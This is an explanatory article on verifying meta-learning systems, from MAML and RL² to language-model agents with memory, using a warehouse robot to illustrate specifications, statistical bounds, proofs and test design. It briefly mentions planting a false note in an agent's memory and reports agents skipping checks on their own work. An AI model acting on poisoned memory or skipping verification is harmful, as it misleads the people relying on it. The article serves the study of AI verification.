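# Verifying AI systems that learn new skills from a few experiences

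## Learning to learn, and what verification means

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the branch of machine learning that trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples or trials. Ordinary machine learning aims at a single task. For example, a developer trains a model on a large set of labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs, then tests it on photographs kept out of the training. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) point out in their survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, that this test does not show whether the same model could tell cats from horses. If the collection instead covered many species, with only ten photographs of each, there would be too few to train a classifier from scratch for any one pair of species. But telling any pair apart involves finding the animal in the picture and comparing ears, noses and outlines, so a system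 that has worked through many pairs may need only a handful of photographs for the next.

A task is one problem with its own rules, such as a pair of species, a new game, a building or a group of patients. Developers assume that the training tasks and the test tasks come from the same population, called the task distribution. Two loops run over these tasks. The inner loop deals with one task at a time and turns a little experience into behaviour. The rule it follows is the system's learning procedure, and what that procedure does on one new task is an adaptation. The outer loop runs across many tasks during training and changes whatever the inner loop depends on, to improve the next adaptation.

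The developer splits each task's data into support examples and query examples. The system adapts to the support examples and is then tested on the query examples, which were not used in the adaptation. The outer loop reduces the error on the query examples, because if it reduced the error on the support examples instead, a system could do well by memorising them. The developer also keeps some whole tasks out of training. After training, the system adapts to each of these tasks from its support examples, and the developer scores it on the query examples.

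### Five attempts at a new site

One example is a warehouse robot that carries bins from the shelves to a packing table. Each warehouse has its own floor, aisles and loads, so each is a new task. The robot gets five attempts at its route in each warehouse before the customer judges it. Those five attempts are its experience budget.

Standard reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error against a numerical reward, needs far more than a few experiences. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, gave a comparison from the Atari video games then used to test such agents. An agent needed tens of thousands of episodes per game, or nearly 40 days of non-stop play, while a human player needed two hours. Duan and colleagues attributed most of the gap to the lack of a good prior, because the agent had to rebuild its knowledge of the world from nothing for every game.

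Warehouses won't let a robot train in their aisles for 40 days, partly because of the cost and partly because a robot still learning to brake could hit staff or stock. The world may also change before the robot finishes learning. Hoppmann and Scholz mention market shocks that shift prices permanently and rain that makes a racing track slippery. Similarly, a customer might rearrange the shelves after a robot has spent a month learning the floor. Developers can get around these problems by running the outer loop in simulation, over thousands of simulated warehouses, and running only the inner loop on the real floor. How well that works depends on how closely the simulated warehouses resemble the real ones.

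### Gradient steps from a learned starting point

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, has the most familiar kind of inner loop. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, written θ. A loss L measures how badly the network does on a task, and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest. Ordinary training takes many thousands of small steps against the gradient. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looked for a starting point from which one step, or a few, would be enough. On task i the inner loop uses the support examples to compute

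θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

where α is the size of the step. The outer loop then measures the loss of the adapted weights θᵢ′ on the query examples, adds up these losses over a batch of tasks, and moves the starting point itself:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Here β is a second step size, and the gradient is with respect to the original θ. Since θᵢ′ depends on θ through the first formula, the outer loop has to differentiate through the inner step, which takes extra computation. Finn and colleagues also tried a version that skips this differentiation and so needs less computation.

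A made-up robot has a single adjustable number, the distance from the shelf at which it starts to brake. It begins at 2 metres, and a polished floor requires 4. The loss is the squared error, (2 − 4)² = 4, and the step size α is 0.25. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 4) = −4, so one step moves the braking point to 3 metres, where the loss is 1. Five steps from the start would leave an error of about 6 centimetres. The outer loop chooses the starting value of 2 metres. If every floor responds equally well to a step, the best start is the average of what the floors need. If some floors respond better than others, MAML gives the floors that a step helps least more weight than ordinary training on all the floors at once would.

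At the real site, the robot uses only the first formula. When it learns by trial and error, each further gradient step needs new attempts made with the changed weights. Five attempts allow either one step computed from all five or five less reliable steps computed from one attempt each. In the first case, the robot drives all five attempts with the same weights and changes them only afterwards.

This quick adaptation may not all be learning. According to Hoppmann and Scholz, later work found that the early layers of a MAML network hardly change during adaptation, so much of the apparent speed comes from features that already suited the new task.

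### A network that learns through its internal state

RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, adapts on site without changing any weights. It uses a recurrent network, which passes a set of internal numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when a new task begins. The outer loop trains the weights by ordinary, slow reinforcement learning to maximise the total reward over all the episodes that the network may spend on a task. This leads the network to explore, because a detour that reduces reward in the first episode can increase it by at least as much in later ones.

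On the polished floor, the robot slides into the shelf on its first attempt. The slide and the poor reward change its hidden state, so on the second attempt it brakes earlier, even though its weights are the same. Nobody programmed this rule; the outer loop found it because it raised the reward across many simulated sites. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) published the same idea in the same month, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and noted that the learned procedure can differ in arbitrary ways from the algorithm that trained it. Anyone verifying such a system therefore cannot assume that a theorem about the training algorithm also holds for the learned procedure.

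In an experiment similar to the robot's situation, *RL²* trained a network to find a target in small random mazes, with two episodes per maze, and tested it on 1,000 new layouts. Successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so the network carried something over. When it was given five episodes, the third, fourth and fifth averaged between 42.6 and 43.9 steps, keeping most of the improvement but not adding to it. In about 8% of these mazes the second path was longer than the first, and occasionally the network kept searching for a target it had already reached in an earlier episode. These figures come from the best of several training runs, which differed greatly. For the robot, this means that the number of attempts used in training matters as well as the number allowed on site, because a learning procedure trained for two attempts may gain little from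 three more.

### A language model that learns from its input and its notes

The most capable systems no longer use either method, although Hoppmann and Scholz still find MAML in many narrow applications, such as medicine and fault diagnosis. They trace a line from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which replaced RL²'s recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Adaptive Agent's training allowed between one and six episodes per task.

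In language models, the outer loop is training to predict text. Developers didn't design it to teach the model how to learn, but the model gains an ability to learn from its input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, called this "in-context learning" and described it as the inner loop of a meta-learning process. A user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) warns that, as with recurrent networks, the inner loop can differ from the outer loop that produced it in its learning rate, way of updating and built-in biases.

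In 2026 the inner loop often spans many attempts and depends heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) formally describes one such arrangement. The memory is empty before the first attempt. During each attempt, the harness builds the prompt from the task description, the current observation, the history of the attempt so far and anything it retrieves from memory. When the attempt ends, an update rule produces the memory for the next one. If a language model plans the warehouse robot's route, the notes after the first attempt might record that the floor by the packing table is slick and that pallets block aisle 4, and the second attempt starts with those notes in the prompt. An inspector can read this memory, unlike a hidden state, but cannot tell from a note alone how the model will act on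 it.

Developers can also train the note-taking in an outer loop. *From Player to Master* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the component that updates an agent's memory between games. On one game, the agent scored −1.36 without memory, −0.23 with structured notes from a note-taker without this training, and 2.03 with notes in the same structure from the trained note-taker.

An agent can also change its weights on the spot. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared this with learning from the input. A fairly small language model worked through a stream of 109 jobs in four environments, including a code repository and a database, and each job was scored before the agent could learn from it. With nothing carried over between jobs, the agent succeeded in 28.8% of attempts on average. Keeping earlier attempts in the input raised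 this to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning on a small set of extra weights raised it to 51.6%. Most of the benefit came through the input, at least for this one model. Agents with past attempts in their input looked up less, as one would hope, but they also frequently skipped inspecting the current job and checking their work, much as a warehouse robot might rely on its notes about the floor instead of looking at it. The weight updates partly restored the habits of inspecting and checking.

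Some systems mix these forms. *ReTTT* (2026) keeps explicit notes and also writes them into temporary weights during the same task. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds libraries of skills, which are stored procedures that an agent can reuse in later sessions. So a system that learns on the spot in 2026 may hold what it has learned in its input, in files, in its weights, or in several of these, and anyone who examines it has to know which.

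### Specification, test, bound and proof

A specification is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. For a system that learns, it must define the final behaviour, the tasks, the experience budget, and whether conduct during the attempts counts. RL² maximises the reward over all episodes on a task, whereas *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* measures an agent by its average score over the last few attempts. If only the fifth attempt counts, a robot can knock over a rack in each of the first four and still get a perfect score.

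For example, a safety specification could require the robot, from the start of its first attempt, to always drive slowly enough to stop before any obstacle its sensors have detected. A competence specification could require that, after five attempts, the robot delivers a bin within four minutes.

A test runs the system and records what happens. For example, the maker might take the robot to 20 warehouses not used in its training, allow it five attempts at each, and then time a delivery. If the robot passes at all 20, the test strictly shows only that it passed at those sites.

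A statistical bound extends the result to untested sites if the 20 warehouses are independent random draws from the population of future customers. If the robot would fail at more than 14% of that population, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding at all 20 warehouses. The maker can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 14%. The bound does not identify which sites will fail, and the claim is not justified if the 20 warehouses all belonged to one chain with the same flooring.

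A proof derives the specification from stated premises, without sampling tasks. A robot moving at speed v that can decelerate at rate a needs v²/2a to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 1 metre. If a separate limiter always keeps v²/2a below the distance to the nearest detected obstacle, the safety specification holds at every site that meets the premises, whatever the learning procedure has written into the weights or the notes. The premises are a minimum grip of the floor, sensors that report distances correctly and a limiter that acts without delay. On a wet patch that halves the grip, the robot needs 2 metres to stop, so the first premise fails and the proof no longer applies to that robot. The proof also doesn't establish the second specification, because a robot that never moves would meet the safety specification without delivering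 anything.

A certificate is a bound or a proof together with its assumptions. Computer scientists often reserve "verify" for proof, but here it covers tests, bounds and proofs, provided that the specification is exact and the assumptions are stated. Verification should target the learning procedure, because a robot that has learned from five attempts at a customer's site no longer behaves quite as it did when it left the factory.

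## Why testing skills does not verify the learner

A policy is a rule that picks an action from what a system observes. Engineers who verify systems trained by reinforcement learning usually wait until training has ended and the policy no longer changes. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), they then give the policy to a solver, a program that searches for violations, together with a property such as avoiding collisions. The solver returns a counterexample, a guarantee, or a list of the regions where the policy is unsafe. For a policy π, a simple safety property looks like this:

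for every input x, π(x) is a safe action in x

A check over time also has to follow where each action leads, but π stays the same throughout.

The warehouse robot has one policy when it arrives at a site and another after five attempts. Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024), in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, treat a learning algorithm as a map A that takes a dataset and returns a model. If the robot's experience D takes the place of the dataset, A(D) is the policy the robot follows after that experience. The learning procedure A can be identical at every site while A(D) differs from site to site. The case against relying on skill tests then runs as follows, with D₀ standing for everything the system experienced before it reached the new site:

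1. A skill test examines A(D₀), the policy the system has on the day of the test.
2. At a new site the system gathers further experience D and acts on A(D).
3. A(D) can differ from A(D₀) in any respect that the learning procedure is able to change.
4. So a pass for A(D₀) does not establish that A(D) would pass. A claim about the system in use has to cover the tasks it may meet and the experiences it may have on them.

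The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which has little force for some learners. Suppose the robot can change only its braking distance, the software keeps that distance between 1 and 6 metres, and braking earlier never makes a collision more likely. A collision test at 1 metre then covers every policy that A can produce. There is no similarly short list of outcomes to test when learning changes a recurrent network's hidden state or a language model's notes.

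The tester also can't prepare the experiences in advance. A robot that never drives down aisle 4 will never detect the pallets there, so D depends on A as well as on the warehouse. By contrast, the developer of an image classifier can choose all the support examples before the classifier receives any.

### Four claims about a learner

"The robot learns safely" could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. Let T be a task, n the experience budget, and Dₖ all of the system's experience up to the end of its k-th attempt at T.

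The competence claim is that the system becomes good enough within the budget:

for a random task T and the experience Dₙ that A gathers on it, the probability that A(Dₙ) scores at least s on T is at least 1 − δ

For the robot, s could be a delivery within four minutes, with n = 5 and δ = 0.14. The claim covers most tasks rather than all, since some warehouses may be too confusing for anyone to learn in five attempts. Zakerinia and colleagues instead use the average loss over tasks and datasets, which can hide failures concentrated in a few tasks. A robot that fails every delivery at one site in ten has the same average loss as a robot that fails one delivery in ten everywhere. Any version of the claim involves two kinds of generalisation, which *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* (Farid and Majumdar, 2021) treats separately. The robot has to generalise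 from five attempts to later deliveries in the same warehouse, and its learning procedure has to generalise from the training warehouses to new ones.

The claim of safety while learning concerns the attempts themselves:

for every task T in the stated class, every experience that can arise on it, and every k from 0 to n − 1, the harm that A(Dₖ) does in the next attempt is at most h

This includes k = 0, when the robot knows nothing about the site. "Every" can be relaxed to a probability, but the maker then has to say how often harm is acceptable. The speed limiter in the previous section was one way to meet this claim.

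The claim of bounded conduct is about the policies that the system ends up with:

for every task T in the class and every experience D of n attempts or more, A(D) belongs to B

Here B is the set of policies that the maker permits, for example all those that never enter a staff walkway. The claim doesn't involve a score, but the maker has to decide which experiences it covers. If a customer praises the robot for rushing, or someone plants a false note in its memory, A will turn that experience into a policy too.

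The retention claim compares the system with its earlier self:

for every earlier task T₀ that the system passed, every new task T and every k, A(Dₖ) scores on T₀ within ε of what A(D₀) scored there, and still respects the limits that A(D₀) respected there

For example, an earlier customer might have taught the robot to avoid a cold room. If B does not cover that room, the robot could forget this limit and still satisfy the claim of bounded conduct.

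Writing specifications for learning itself has some precedent. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) proposed monitoring three properties while an agent learns: how well it has learned its environment, how far its policy is from the best one, and how many more interactions it will need. All three concern competence, so a learner could do well on them and still violate the other claims.

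### A robot that passes every skill test

In a hypothetical example, a robot's maker has mapped 20 demonstration warehouses and stored a route and a braking distance for each. The maker tests the robot 1,000 times in each one. The robot delivers every bin within four minutes, hits nothing and keeps out of the staff walkways. More tests of the same kind would give the same result.

The robot has no stored route for a customer's warehouse, so it has to learn one there. Its learning procedure is to pick five of 40 possible routes at random, drive each at full speed, and keep the fastest. The memory has room for 20 sites, and when it is full, a new entry replaces the oldest.

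Suppose only two of the 40 routes are quick enough. The chance that five random picks miss both is (35/40) × (34/39), or about 76%, so the robot fails to become competent at roughly three out of four such sites. If the floor is slick, driving at full speed on the first attempt sends it into a rack, which violates safety while learning. Suppose also that both quick routes cross a staff walkway. The procedure compares only delivery times, so if the robot finds a quick route, it drives among the staff, which violates bounded conduct. Storing the new route also deletes the oldest one, so when the robot returns to the first demonstration warehouse, where it passed 1,000 times, it has to start again from nothing, and retention fails.

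Each repair helps with only part of this. A limiter could prevent the collision with the rack, and a larger memory would stop the robot from forgetting. With a search that always found the fastest route, the robot would meet the competence claim, but it would drive through the walkway at every such site instead of at about a quarter of them. So evidence of better learning can't replace evidence about conduct, and it may even be a reason to check conduct again.

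### How developers can buy skill

The robot's stored routes are an example of a general problem that the AI researcher François Chollet described in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A system's skill at a task can come from prior knowledge the developer built in, experience of the task, or the system's own ability to generalise. With unlimited prior knowledge and experience, a developer can reach whatever level of skill the test demands, and the system may need hardly any ability to generalise. Chollet's example is a hash table, which stores responses to situations and looks them up. With enough entries it can reach a high score, but the score is little evidence of how it would respond to a situation unlike any of its entries. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks based on Chollet's work, still gives this as its reason for not measuring skill alone.

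Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. He distinguished the intelligent system, which learns, from the skill program that it produces, which stays frozen during the evaluation. These correspond to A and A(D). Leaving out some of the indices, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks T of ω · θ · Σ P_C · GD / (P + E)

The average is over a chosen scope of tasks. For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as sufficient, and ω is a weight for how much the evaluator values the task. The sum is over curricula C, the possible courses of experience that bring the system to that level, and P_C is the probability of each.

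The fraction is the efficiency, and its terms use algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that does a given job. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the shortest solution to the evaluation that is not explained by the shortest of the programs that do best in training. It is near 0 if that program also solves the evaluation, and it rises as the evaluation departs from the training. P is the share of the solution already in the system at the start. E is the share that the experience supplied, counting only information that is relevant and new to the system, so a repeated example adds nothing.

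Suppose two systems reach the same θ on the same task, with GD = 0.6. The first had most of the solution built in, with P = 0.8 and E = 0.1, so its efficiency is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The second started with P = 0.1 and needed E = 0.2, so its efficiency is 0.6/0.3, or 2. A skill test would rate them equally, but the second scores three times as high on Chollet's measure. Nobody can calculate these values for a real system, because they depend on the length of the shortest program, which no algorithm can compute in general. In practice, a test designer can use the formula to decide what to control: how much the system already knows about the task, how much experience it gets, and how much the evaluation differs from that experience.

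Used as a specification, Chollet's measure covers only the competence claim. Chollet named "risk efficiency", which would account for harm during learning, as a possible extension but left it out of the formula. A robot that reaches the skill threshold θ by using the staff walkway therefore gets full credit unless the task's score penalises that route. Forgetting cannot lower the system's score either, because its state resets between tasks.

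Several later papers dispute defining intelligence as efficiency of learning. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the counterexample of a language model with frozen parameters that reliably answers one kind of problem. The model cannot learn, yet the paper's definition counts it as intelligent in that domain. This dispute is mostly about the word "intelligence". The argument about verification depends only on treating the rate of acquiring skill as a separate dimension, which the paper also does.

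*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that the definition presupposes a constant rate of learning. The formula doesn't seem to require one, since it adds up experience whatever the pace, but a single ratio doesn't show the pace, which matters to anyone setting a budget. The RL² network in the previous section, for example, improved between its first and second episodes in a maze and hardly at all after that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzles may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. Any competence claim is likewise limited to the tasks in its scope.

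### The learner as one fixed policy

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that learners need a new kind of verification. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, where a history is the whole sequence of past actions and observations, and states that there is "no real distinction between an agent and a policy". On this view, the robot together with its memory is one policy from the day it leaves the factory. Its inputs get longer, but the function never changes, so the second premise describes a change in the input as if it were a change of policy. The engineer can go back to checking a fixed π, with histories as the inputs x.

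Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning represents a learner's uncertainty about its task as part of the state. The standard model of a task, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities with which each action leads to the next state. The learner does not know these probabilities. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) combines the ordinary state s and the history h into an augmented state (s, h), from which Bayes' rule gives the learner's current beliefs about the task. Given a prior over tasks, the probabilities of moving between augmented states are known, so the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed solution. This solution maps augmented states to actions, and *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls it the "optimal learning policy".

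For example, suppose that half of all warehouse floors are slick, and that a robot braking at the usual distance slides with probability 0.9 on a slick floor and 0.2 on a normal one. A fixed rule tells it to brake early whenever the probability of a slick floor exceeds 0.7. Before the first attempt that probability is 0.5, and the robot brakes as usual. If it slides, the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

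and on the second attempt the robot brakes early. An observer would say that it has learned, although the rule is the same as before.

Systems like RL² come close to this in practice. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argues that training a network with memory on many tasks leads it to behave as if it made such Bayesian updates, storing the necessary statistics in its memory. The analysis assumes that the true task belongs to the class of tasks the system was trained on. If the customer's floor is dry in the morning and icy by noon, both of the robot's hypotheses are wrong. The policy is still one fixed function of the history, but we no longer have any reason to think it is a good one.

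So the critic is right that each of the four claims is equivalent to a property of one policy over histories. But the skill tests are still inadequate, because the made-up robot's history contained no experience of a customer's site in any of its 20,000 test runs, and its failures occur after histories that do. Abel and colleagues also prove that any agent can be described, in infinitely many ways, as a learning rule that switches between base policies, where a learning rule is a function that selects a base policy for each history. Since every agent can be described either as one policy or as a learning rule, the choice has to depend on which description makes a check feasible.

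### How many histories there are

With 4 actions and 2 possible observations, each step has 8 possible outcomes, so there are 8²⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, histories of 20 steps. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 36 years, and one more step would multiply that time by eight. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that nobody can solve large Bayes-adaptive problems exactly because the number of augmented states also grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

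The figure of 10¹⁸ overstates the difficulty for some systems. If the policy always takes the same action after the same history, only the observations can vary, which leaves 2²⁰ histories, or about a million, and a computer could go through those quickly. But a robot whose camera distinguishes 100 scenes would have 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ histories even with a deterministic policy. There can also be fewer cases to check if the system's memory keeps only a summary of the history. For the robot with two hypotheses about the floor, only the number of slides matters, and after 20 braking attempts that number can take just 21 values. A learned memory rarely comes with such a compact summary, and anyone relying on one must first prove that the network uses nothing else.

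Solvers also don't need to check histories one at a time, because they can reason about whole sets of inputs. To handle memory, the oldest general method copies a recurrent network once for each time step, which produces an ordinary network without memory. According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), this adds (t − 1) · n nodes to a network with n memory units when the property covers t steps. With 100 memory units and 500 steps, that is 49,900 new nodes, and the difficulty of verification grows exponentially with the size of the network.

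Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, developed faster methods and established the limits of any method. They model the agents and their surroundings with linear inequalities and allow a set of possible starting conditions. A verifier could include the floor's unknown grip in that set, and so cover a whole family of warehouses in one proof. In principle, an algorithm can always settle whether a property holds over a fixed number of steps, but no algorithm can settle every case in which a property must hold forever. Hosseini and colleagues did prove some of those cases. For the robot, safety over five attempts of limited length is the easier kind of property, while bounded conduct and retention are the harder kind if the robot never stops learning.

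An estimate of how often violations occur may also be more useful than a yes-or-no answer. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, formulated the problem for an agent with memory. For a given observation, they look for a hidden state that some history could have produced and that leads to a forbidden action. Standard solvers enclose the hidden states in a simple shape, such as a box. The shape also contains states that no history can produce, which causes false alarms. Marzari and Marchesini proved that measuring the unsafe share exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as a class of counting problems that have no known efficient solution.

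They therefore run the policy, record the hidden states that occur, and train a classifier to recognise such states. Samples that the classifier accepts give an estimate of the unsafe share, with a stated margin of error and level of confidence. This works for systems too large for the exact methods. But the classifier learns what is possible from the histories that the policy produced in training. An unfamiliar warehouse can lead the robot into histories that never occurred in training, and the estimate gives no assurance about those. To find out what the learner does with them, it has to be tested by letting it learn on tasks that were not part of its training.

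## How much a handful of test tasks can show

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot tests it in 20 new warehouses. In each one, the robot makes its five learning attempts, and then the maker scores 50 deliveries. The 1,000 results provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent results would, because the 50 deliveries at one warehouse share the same floor, the same aisles and whatever the robot learned there. If it learned to brake too late, many of the 50 will probably fail for that reason. The next customer wants to know how the robot will perform in another new warehouse, and the maker has only 20 warehouses on which to base a prediction.

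Each task therefore counts as one piece of evidence, however many attempts the learner makes. Some benchmarks already score learners this way. *VRL-Bench* (2026) tests how language-model agents learn over repeated attempts at computer tasks. It allows up to a fixed number of complete trials per task and stops at the first success. Its score is the share of tasks solved, so a task that took six trials still counts as one result.

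### What repeated attempts are worth

Repeated attempts do carry some information. Let p be the success rate over all warehouses and pᵢ the rate at warehouse i. A single delivery either succeeds or fails, so its variance is p(1 − p). Two deliveries at the same warehouse have a covariance of σ², the variance of pᵢ between warehouses. Their correlation is therefore

ρ = σ² / (p(1 − p))

It is 0 if all warehouses are equally hard for the robot, and 1 if every warehouse produces either only successes or only failures. The variance of the average of m deliveries at one warehouse consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

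[m · p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) · ρ · p(1 − p)] / m² = (p(1 − p)/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the deliveries were independent, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Correlation multiplies this by the factor in square brackets, which statisticians call the design effect. Averaging over several warehouses does not change this factor. With 50 deliveries per warehouse and ρ = 0.3, it is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the maker's 1,000 deliveries give an estimate about as precise as 1,000 / 15.7 ≈ 64 independent deliveries would.

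If 90% of the deliveries succeeded, a maker who treated them as independent would report a margin of error of ±1.9 percentage points. With 64 independent deliveries, the margin is ±7.4 points. This is still slightly too narrow, because 20 warehouses give only a rough estimate of how much warehouses differ. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found in simulations that analysts need to correct the degrees of freedom as well as the sample size. For 20 warehouses, correcting both widens the margin to about ±7.9 points.

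More deliveries at the same sites would add little information. Ten per site are already equivalent to 54 independent deliveries, and as m grows, that number approaches but never exceeds 20/ρ, or about 67.

The value of 0.3 is made up, and real values vary a lot. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name, collected 20 answers to each prompt and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers therefore gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. Landolsi and Kahl (2024), in *Tiny models from tiny data*, derived the same variance formula for few-shot image classification. Their method had an average accuracy of about 93% and a standard deviation between tasks of about 2.8 points, which imply a ρ of only 0.012. Because the method needed heavy computation for every new task, they used 120 tasks with many query images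 each, instead of the usual 600 tasks with few. Their margin of error was 0.50 points, close to the 0.48 that an earlier and more variable method had with 600 tasks. Using fewer sites with more trials at each would be a bad choice for the robot, because its results depend far more on the site.

When the groups differ in size, a tester can use the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). It adds a term to the ordinary variance for each pair of results from the same group, so the tester doesn't have to estimate ρ separately.

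Tasks can also come in groups, such as warehouses run by one chain, and 20 such tasks then provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) found a related effect on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair jobs taken from several code repositories. When three quarters of the jobs were selected with at least one from every repository, fewer than a quarter of the comparisons between agents were left unresolved. Selecting the same number in proportion to each repository's size left at least a quarter unresolved.

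### When every task ends in success

The earlier bound of 14% for 20 clean warehouses is one case of a general rule. A robot that would fail at a share q of all warehouses passes at n independently drawn ones with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough to bring this down to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

For q = 5% the right-hand side is 58.4, so the maker needs 59 warehouses without a failure. For q = 1% it is 298.1, so the maker needs 299. As a rule of thumb, n tasks without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is at most 3/n. Kaur (2026) uses the same bound in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models, and credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

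The number of clean tasks required grows quickly as the claimed failure rate falls. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 tasks takes 2,995 clean tasks. Kaur also calculated how far 520 clean trials help to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. Those trials multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77, which is only weak evidence for the lower one.

The textbook margin of error, known as the Wald interval, is unreliable for small samples with high scores. For 20 successes out of 20, it runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean the success rate is known exactly. Anglin found it among the least accurate methods in simulations of such cases. The Wilson interval, one of the better alternatives, runs from about 84% to 100% for the same result.

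The bound of 59 tasks has several limits:

- It requires a clean record and a plan fixed in advance. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 93 tasks for the same claim. A maker who replaces a failed site with a new one can't use the bound at all.
- It often rejects good robots. A robot that fails at only 1% of sites still has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59.
- It counts a late bin and a crushed foot as one failure each, and it depends on what the tester counts as a failure at all.
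- It applies only to the population that the tasks came from, and whether that population resembles the customers' sites is a separate matter.

Suppose one robot always fails at 5% of warehouses, while another has a 5% chance of failing at any warehouse, depending on how its learning attempts there go. If each robot learns once at each warehouse tested, both are equally likely to pass every test. The first robot's maker needs to find out what is wrong at the warehouses where it fails, while the second's needs a learning procedure that depends less on luck.

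### Luck in the few experiences

The best-known evidence on this kind of luck comes from image classifiers. In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) studied how much a meta-learning system's accuracy depends on which support examples it receives. They tested six methods, including MAML, on three standard photo datasets. Each task had five classes that were not in the training data, with one, five or ten support images per class.

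For each class, the researchers set aside 400 unaltered photographs as possible support examples and 200 as query images. To find the worst support images, a search program started with a random set, tried every candidate in the first position, and kept the one that gave the lowest accuracy after adaptation. It then did the same for each of the other positions, and went through all the positions three times. To find the best support images, it ran the same search but kept the candidate that gave the highest accuracy.

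In one task the classes were snail, red pepper, bed, plain and telephone. Choosing the worst snail image lowered accuracy to 53.8%, also choosing the worst red pepper image lowered it to 37%, and doing the same for all five classes lowered it to 2.9%. Guessing would give 20%. Across the benchmarks, Agarwal and colleagues found natural images that gave accuracies as low as 4% and others as high as 95%. On the CIFAR-FS collection, the method MetaOptNet-SVM averaged 71% with one random support image per class, 5% with the worst images and 88% with the best. Ten images per class raised the average to 87%, but the worst case was still 22%.

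The worst cases don't predict how a system will perform in ordinary use. The search that found them needed the correct labels of the query images, which no user has, and Agarwal and colleagues say that bad support sets are not prevalent. But they found many such sets, and most of the images they inspected looked like normal members of their class, so someone choosing support images by eye could pick a bad set without noticing.

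They also tried to fix the problem by training on the worst support examples. MetaOptNet-SVM's worst accuracy rose from 10% to 93% on the training tasks but stayed at about 5% on new tasks. A developer who had checked only the training tasks would have concluded that the problem was solved.

These networks are small and old by the standards of 2026. For a language model, the corresponding choices are which examples to put in the prompt and in what order. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. In *Order Matters* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues measured the effects of both choices on newer models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and on GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. For each problem set, they drew ten sets of examples and tried each in ten orders. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.3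 percentage points when they changed the examples and 2.0 points when they changed only the order. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples.

That is far less than the range that Agarwal and colleagues found, but the two results are hard to compare because Li and colleagues drew sets at random, whereas Agarwal and colleagues searched for the worst. A small standard deviation over ten random sets doesn't rule out a rare set that ruins performance. Li and colleagues could find a good order by testing many orders on about 250 labelled examples, but an order that worked well for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set.

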